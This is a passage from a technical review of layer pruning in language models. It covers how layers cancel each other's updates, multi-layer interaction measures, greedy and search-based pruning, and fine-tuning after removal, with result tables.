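Some compensation happens without a backup. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, many layers partly reverse the update of the layer just before. The cosine similarity between the two updates was typically about −0.2. Shrinking a layer's update made the next layer oppose it less. Removing the update entirely could even make the next layer add something in the missing direction, especially early in the model.

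Suppose a layer adds 1.0 in some direction and the next layer normally subtracts 0.6. If we remove the first layer and the second stops subtracting, the residual stream loses only 0.4. Ablation correctly measures the first layer's net contribution here, because the other 0.6 would never have reached the output. Ablation therefore understates a layer's importance when later layers replace its missing update, but not when they only stop cancelling it.

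Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B hardly changes the updates that later layers make, so late layers should interact less than early ones. Even so, the increase in loss from skipping several late layers together may not equal the sum of the increases from skipping each one alone, because the loss is nonlinear.

### What layers compute only together

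Kim and Lim measure interactions in the hidden state instead of the loss. Their two-layer measure is the bracket from the first section, the part of a layer's update that depends on an earlier layer being present. They extend it to larger groups by inclusion and exclusion. Let $F^S(h)$ be the result of running only the layers in $S$. For three layers, the joint part is

$$U_{123} = F^{123} - (F^{12}+F^{13}+F^{23}) + (F^{1}+F^{2}+F^{3}) - h.$$

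Suppose layers 1 and 2 each add a mark to the stream, and layer 3 adds a vector $c$ only if both marks are present. Everything else in the formula cancels, leaving $U_{123} = c$. If layer 3 depended on only one of the marks, $U_{123}$ would be zero.

Kim and Lim divided the length of $U$ by the length of the last layer's actual update and tracked this ratio through training for groups of two to six neighbouring layers. Each cell below gives the ratio at the first and last checkpoints they measured. The first Pythia checkpoint is untrained, but the first checkpoints of OLMo and Amber, another open research model, come after some training.

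| Model | Two layers | Three layers | Six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.30 → 0.54 | 0.11 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 1.40 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.39 → 0.80 | 0.19 → 0.74 | 0.07 → 1.08 |
| Amber-7B | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.12 → 0.36 | 0.03 → 0.37 |

The ratio rose in all seven models studied, for every group size. In Pythia-1.4B, it began to rise only after about 2 billion tokens of training.

A high six-layer ratio shows that the last layer's update depends more on the earlier layers than it did before training, but it doesn't show that the model performs a calculation that needs all six layers. The ratio combines 32 versions of the last layer's update, each computed with different earlier layers present, adding half of them and subtracting the other half. If the versions differed by unrelated errors of about a quarter of their length, the errors alone would add up to a ratio of 1.4.

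Kim and Lim tested whether the joint part matters to the output by subtracting it from the stream and comparing the damage with that from subtracting a random vector of the same length. Subtracting the joint part did more damage in all 35 comparisons. For three layers of Pythia-6.9B, it multiplied perplexity by 809, compared with 2.0 for the random vector. The gap was sometimes tiny in Amber, such as factors of 1.10 and 1.04 for four layers. Random vectors are a weak control because most directions in a large hidden state probably matter less than those the layers write to.

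Kim and Lim also used the ratio to choose runs of neighbouring layers to remove, reasoning that layers with a small joint part are safer to lose. They compared the ratio with the CKA similarity of the hidden states at different layers. The table shows perplexity after removing the safest run according to each score.

| Model | Intact | Layers removed | Smallest joint part | Highest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
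| Pythia-6.9B | 19.3 | 2 | 35.8 | 32.4 |
| | | 4 | 39.7 | 38.8 |
| OLMo-1B | 24.4 | 2 | 49.3 | 88.9 |
| | | 4 | 173.8 | 183.4 |
| Amber-7B | 11.0 | 2 | 23.8 | 55.7 |
| | | 4 | 40.7 | 49.9 |

Similarity did better in 12 of the 15 comparisons on Pythia models, mostly by small margins. The joint part did better in four of the six comparisons on OLMo and Amber. On Amber, similarity had almost no correlation with the damage from removing a run of layers, while the joint part had correlations of 0.32 to 0.57.

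A small joint part doesn't make layers safe to remove, since each layer may matter on its own. On Pythia-1B, the two consecutive layers with the smallest joint part were layers 1 and 2, and removing them raised perplexity from 30 to 233. Removing the pair chosen by similarity raised it only to 76.

### Ranking once, re-ranking and searching

The simplest way to remove several layers is one-shot pruning, which scores every layer once and deletes those with the lowest scores. Greedy pruning deletes one layer, scores the rest again, and repeats. In the example with A and B, one-shot pruning could delete both, while greedy pruning would delete one, and the new scores would then show that the other had become essential.

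Greedy pruning can still miss the best set of layers to remove because it never restores a layer. Suppose removing A alone raises perplexity by 0.1 and removing B or C alone raises it by 0.2, but removing any pair that includes A raises it by 3.0, while removing B and C together raises it by 0.4. Greedy pruning removes A first, so it can't choose B and C, the best pair. Search methods avoid this by comparing whole sets, but they can't try every set because there are about 3.4 million ways to remove 7 layers from 32. One-shot pruning needs only 32 measurements, and greedy pruning needs 203.

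Kim and colleagues compared seven methods using the same scores and calibration data. Beam search keeps the five best partial sets of layers at each step instead of one. Bayesian optimization tries 200 whole sets and uses the results so far to choose the next. This table gives perplexity, averaged over three texts, when each method minimized perplexity on C4.

| Model | Layers removed | One-shot | Greedy | Beam search | Bayesian optimization |
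|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 7 | 19.4 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.4 |
| | 9 | 28.5 | 28.4 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 7 | 21.0 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 19.6 |
| | 9 | 28.2 | 49.9 | 25.5 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 25.4 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 22.9 |
| | 9 | 32.4 | 27.6 | 27.6 | 27.6 |

With seven layers removed, no method lowered perplexity by more than 10% compared with one-shot pruning. With nine removed, beam search lowered it by 8 to 15%, but other methods sometimes did much worse than one-shot. In the clearest case, greedy pruning of LLaMA-3.1-8B gave slightly lower perplexity than one-shot on C4, the text it was optimizing for. On LAMBADA, a set of story passages, its perplexity was 93, compared with 41 for one-shot. More thorough optimization can therefore lower perplexity on the calibration text while raising it on other text.

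Modelling interactions explicitly did not always help either. One of the seven methods estimates the interaction between each pair of layers, and it gave the worst perplexity of the seven, 120, when nine layers were removed from Qwen3-8B.

The results for accuracy were also mixed. When Kim and colleagues chose which layers to remove by how strongly the model preferred right answers, greedy pruning of Qwen3-8B scored 61.0% with seven layers removed and 60.1% with nine, compared with 55.4% and 53.3% for one-shot pruning. On LLaMA-3.1-8B with seven removed, no method beat one-shot's 62.5%. Searching also took longer. On LLaMA-3-8B, one-shot pruning took 9 minutes, greedy pruning 54 minutes and beam search nearly four hours. They used only one random seed, so small differences may not be reliable.

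Hinostroza and colleagues found a larger benefit from re-ranking when they scored layers by accuracy. With a quarter of Mistral-7B's layers removed, accuracy on MathInstruct was 0.44 with re-ranking and 0.22 without it. The scores changed a lot as they removed layers. Layer 17 was moderately important at first but became highly important after they removed several later layers. Several layers whose removal had initially raised accuracy no longer looked harmful once layer 23 had been removed.

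On LLaMA-3-8B, re-ranking by accuracy raised the average over eight benchmarks from 60.6% to 67.5%, although more than half of the gain came from BoolQ. Re-ranking by cosine similarity barely changed the average, from 59.9% to 59.5%. Removing a layer can't change the cosine similarity of the layers before it and only slightly changes that of later layers, so the ranking stays much the same.

### Removing more layers can do less harm

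*EvoPress* (Sieberling, Kuznedelev et al., 2024) gives an example from Llama-3-8B in which removing additional layers reverses much of the increase in perplexity. The intact model has a perplexity of 5.54 on Wikipedia text. Removing one set of layers and sublayers raised it to 188, but removing the same set plus several more raised it only to 24.4. The additional removals also lowered perplexity on two other text datasets.

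This can happen if a later layer cancels part of an earlier layer's update. Suppose one layer adds 5 to a number in the stream and a later layer subtracts 5. Removing either layer alone leaves an error of 5, but removing both leaves none. The partial reversals that Patrawala and colleagues found make this explanation plausible, but Sieberling and colleagues didn't trace the cause in their example.

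Their search method, EvoPress, starts with one set of layers to remove. It makes several copies of that set, each with a small change, such as restoring one layer and removing another. It keeps the set whose removal gives the lowest KL divergence from the intact model's output, and repeats. As a test, they grouped Llama-3-8B's layers into 16 pairs of neighbours and measured all 8,008 ways of removing six pairs. EvoPress found the best one after trying 56 models.

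This quick success suggests that small changes to the set usually have small, fairly predictable effects, despite the striking exception. If interactions between layers were large and erratic everywhere, a search that improves the set one swap at a time would often get stuck.

### Healing after removal

Healing, a brief fine-tuning after layers are removed, lets the remaining layers adapt. In tests by Hinostroza and colleagues on LLaMA-3-8B, healing nearly eliminated the difference between ranking layers by accuracy and ranking them by cosine similarity when a quarter of the layers were removed, but not when half were.

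Their description of random choice as competitive at 25% doesn't fit their detailed results. The table gives average accuracy over the eight benchmarks, calculated from those results. The intact model, without fine-tuning, averages 70.0%.

| Share of layers removed | Healed? | Ranked by accuracy | Ranked by cosine similarity | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | No | 67.5% | 59.5% | 37.5% |
| 25% | Yes | 73.2% | 72.6% | 62.7% |
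| 50% | No | 50.5% | 34.8% | 29.6% |
| 50% | Yes | 60.9% | 53.6% | 46.9% |

At 25%, healing reduced the gap between the two rankings from 8 points to less than 1, but choosing layers at random still scored about 10 points lower. Some of the random scores without healing are well below chance on two-option tests, which suggests a failed run, so healing may have helped those models less than the table implies.

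The healed models also had an advantage unrelated to repair. Hinostroza and colleagues fine-tuned each one on training questions from the benchmark used to test it, then reported its best score on the test questions across ten rounds. This explains how a model missing a quarter of its layers could beat the intact one, which had no such training. The fine-tuning may have taught the models the benchmark instead of restoring what the missing layers did.

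Repairing a model after removing layers can also change which layers are best to remove. *When Does Blockwise Additivity Break?* reports that Su and colleagues found the best set becomes a single run of neighbouring layers when a simple linear correction follows the removal. Without the correction, neighbours tend to be the most damaging layers to remove together. One possible reason for the change is that a single run leaves only one gap to correct, while scattered removals leave several.
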